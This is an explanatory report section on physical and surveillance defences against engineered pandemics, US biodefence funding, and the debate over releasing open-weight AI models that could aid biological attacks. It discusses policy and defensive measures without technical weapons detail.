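In 2025, RAND researchers examined physical defences against three difficult scenarios. In one, a respiratory disease spreads too fast for vaccines and drugs to help in time. In another, it spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, so ordinary detection fails. In the last, the germ also multiplies and persists in the environment, so avoiding infected people isn't enough. The researchers judged physical defences plausible in all three, at a price that a single government, and possibly philanthropists, could afford. This was an analysis on paper, and they say it still needs much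 refinement.

**Early detection by sequencing.** Most infections leave traces in sewage, whether or not the infected people see a doctor. The American government's wastewater monitoring system, which began in 2020, covers 500 to 600 sites, but it tests only for a short list of known diseases, including COVID-19, influenza A and measles. An engineered virus not on the list could go unnoticed.

Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample and using computers to identify what is there. SecureBio, the nonprofit whose researchers reviewed the novices' conversations with AI, runs the main American pilot, which had 31 sampling sites in 19 cities in November 2025. The pilot has detected measles in Hawaii and West Nile virus in Missouri, where doctors also confirmed cases. Both are known diseases, so the pilot hasn't yet shown that it would recognise a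 new one among the many harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued.

AI can help with that sorting, and SecureBio is developing a language model for genetic sequences for this purpose. But the bioengineer Drew Endy, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), called it an open question whether designing a new harmful function with AI is easier than detecting it with AI.

Raising the alarm a week earlier helps as much as finishing a vaccine a week sooner, but only if someone acts on it. The United States has no agreed threshold at which a detection automatically releases money or starts vaccine work. Its older detection system, BioWatch, has sampled the air of major cities for more than twenty years. It has run over 7 million tests and reported 149 detections, all of natural traces rather than attacks, so officials are used to alarms that turn out not to matter.

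**Protective equipment.** An N95 mask has to stop at least 95% of fine particles in laboratory tests, whatever germ the particles carry. Actual protection is lower because badly fitting masks let air in around the edges and stored masks may not reach people in time. In early 2020, hospitals ran short within weeks. A stockpile would have to be large and close to the people who need it, and workers in food, power and water would need training to use the masks.

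**Cleaner indoor air.** Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs from a room. Bengio and colleagues list reducing indoor transmission among the measures that could probably lower biological risk, whether or not AI plays a part, but warn that there is little evidence on how well most such measures would work against AI-related threats. Glycol vapours, which seem to dry out airborne germs, are at an earlier stage, and researchers are still establishing how well they work.

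**Germicidal light.** Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of germs. Lamps that emit far-UVC, a short-wavelength kind, appear safe to use in occupied rooms, unlike older germicidal lamps. They are still expensive, and mainly enthusiasts and researchers have installed them, partly because the building's owner pays for them while everyone who breathes the air benefits.

These defences help people survive an outbreak, but an open-weight AI model contributes little to most of them, such as masks and better ventilation in schools. It could help a small laboratory analyse genetic sequences. If governments provided such protection widely, the case for releasing capable models would be stronger, because an attack would do less damage.

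### Money and priorities

American biodefence funding has been unstable. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the agency that pays companies to develop medical countermeasures by $361 million, more than a third. It would also have taken $100 million from the programme that buys finished ones and halved the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress rejected nearly all of these cuts and gave the two countermeasure programmes small increases.

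In August 2025, the US health department ended contracts worth about $500 million for developing mRNA vaccines against several respiratory viruses (Pandora Report, 2025). Developing a vaccine in 100 days depends on this kind of advance work.

CGSR, the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, held a biosecurity workshop and published a summary in April (CGSR, 2026). The summary concluded that both the threats and the opportunities had grown in two years. One question for participants was how to strengthen defences with "fewer resources and authorities".

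In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made AI the sixteenth priority in a technology programme that the commission proposed in 2021. The report recommends investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, countermeasures and tracing the source of an outbreak. It also recommends secure facilities for testing models, including open-weight ones, before release. The commission is a privately funded group of former senior policymakers that can recommend spending but has no budget of its own.

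According to the commission, defenders will need secure access to the best AI systems, well-organised biological data and people trained in both AI and biodefence, all in place before a crisis. Only the first of these needs concerns AI models, and vetted access to hosted models could meet it, at least in countries whose institutions the developers trust. Laboratories elsewhere are less certain to get that access, so they have a stronger case for open weights.

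Work on the military side is at an early stage. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) drew on five expert workshops to propose research questions in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*. They expect AI to help with detection and crisis response and to help attackers build more sophisticated weapons, which makes the old ways of thinking about the offence-defence balance harder to apply.

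### Learning from the first harmful case

Meta's promise to adjust its strategy if harmful biological examples emerge relies on society surviving the first one and learning from it.

People have made many technologies safer by fixing them after accidents. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause, and regulators can ground every aircraft of that type until the manufacturer fixes it. This works because the crash harms a limited number of people, the investigators can usually find out what went wrong, and the airlines can stop flying the plane.

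A biological attack could be limited in the same way if the agent doesn't spread from person to person. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died, and the country had time to respond. But with a contagious agent, the first attack might cause a pandemic. If cases double every week, 100 cases become 1,600 during four weeks of debate about whether to change strategy.

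Investigators might also never learn that an AI model had helped, since no developer logs what people ask a downloaded copy. The forensic tools the commission wants might identify the laboratory an agent came from, but not necessarily who or what had advised the attacker. Without a seized computer or a confession, nobody could be sure that the attack was the kind of harm Zuckerberg had in mind.

Even if they were sure, Meta couldn't withdraw the model, so it would remain available to anyone inspired by the attack. Governments could still tighten controls on materials.

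Withholding a model is easier to reverse than releasing it, since a developer that waits a year can still publish the weights. This favours caution when the danger is uncertain, but waiting can also do permanent harm. If open access would have led to a treatment a year sooner, some patients will die during the delay.

Society can also learn too narrow a lesson from an attack. American spending on biodefence rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, which shows that governments can respond quickly to a small attack. Much of the money went on anthrax, the agent used in the 2001 attack. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that one anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the national stockpile's budget over the previous decade.

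### The case against waiting

Past attacks have been rare, and most have failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and a trained virologist, but the ten biological attacks it attempted in the 1990s had no effect. In one, it used a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. It killed people only when it turned to nerve gas. Clarke (1999), writing from the White House in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, reported that many people thought the government's new biodefence programme exaggerated the threat, because they considered biological weapons too unpredictable and believed the only large weapons programme had ended with the Soviet Union.

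In an October 2025 article summarised by CGSR, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus similarly argue that advances in biotechnology don't automatically lead countries to start weapons programmes.

This record is some evidence that the danger is small, but it can't show that it is negligible. No known attack in the past 50 years has started an epidemic that kept spreading. By a standard statistical rule, that is consistent with a yearly chance of such an epidemic as high as about 6%. The true chance is probably much lower, given how badly Aum did, but almost all of the record predates AI models that could tell an incompetent group what it was doing wrong.

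The benefits of open tools are easier to see. Infectious diseases kill millions of people every year, even without an attacker. Biohub, the research organisation Zuckerberg founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan, has published open models of proteins and cells, which he says are helping scientists make discoveries and design drugs. The COVID-19 vaccines came quickly partly because scientists had put the virus's genetic sequence online. But the sequence was information about a threat, and once a threat is spreading, such information helps defenders far more than attackers.

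Many biological AI tools can help both attackers and defenders. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Restricting all biological AI tools to control the minority with high potential for misuse would do a lot of damage to medicine.

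Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on a RAND team's proposals for a compromise. Drug companies already keep much of their data and many of their tools private, so the greater worry is what universities and research institutes publish. Guerra, who discussed the roadmap with Axios, wants large public projects to produce the data scientists need to cure diseases, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. Someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate, and researchers without a well-known institution would probably wait longest for access. But most biological data would stay open, and officials could loosen restrictions that proved unnecessary.
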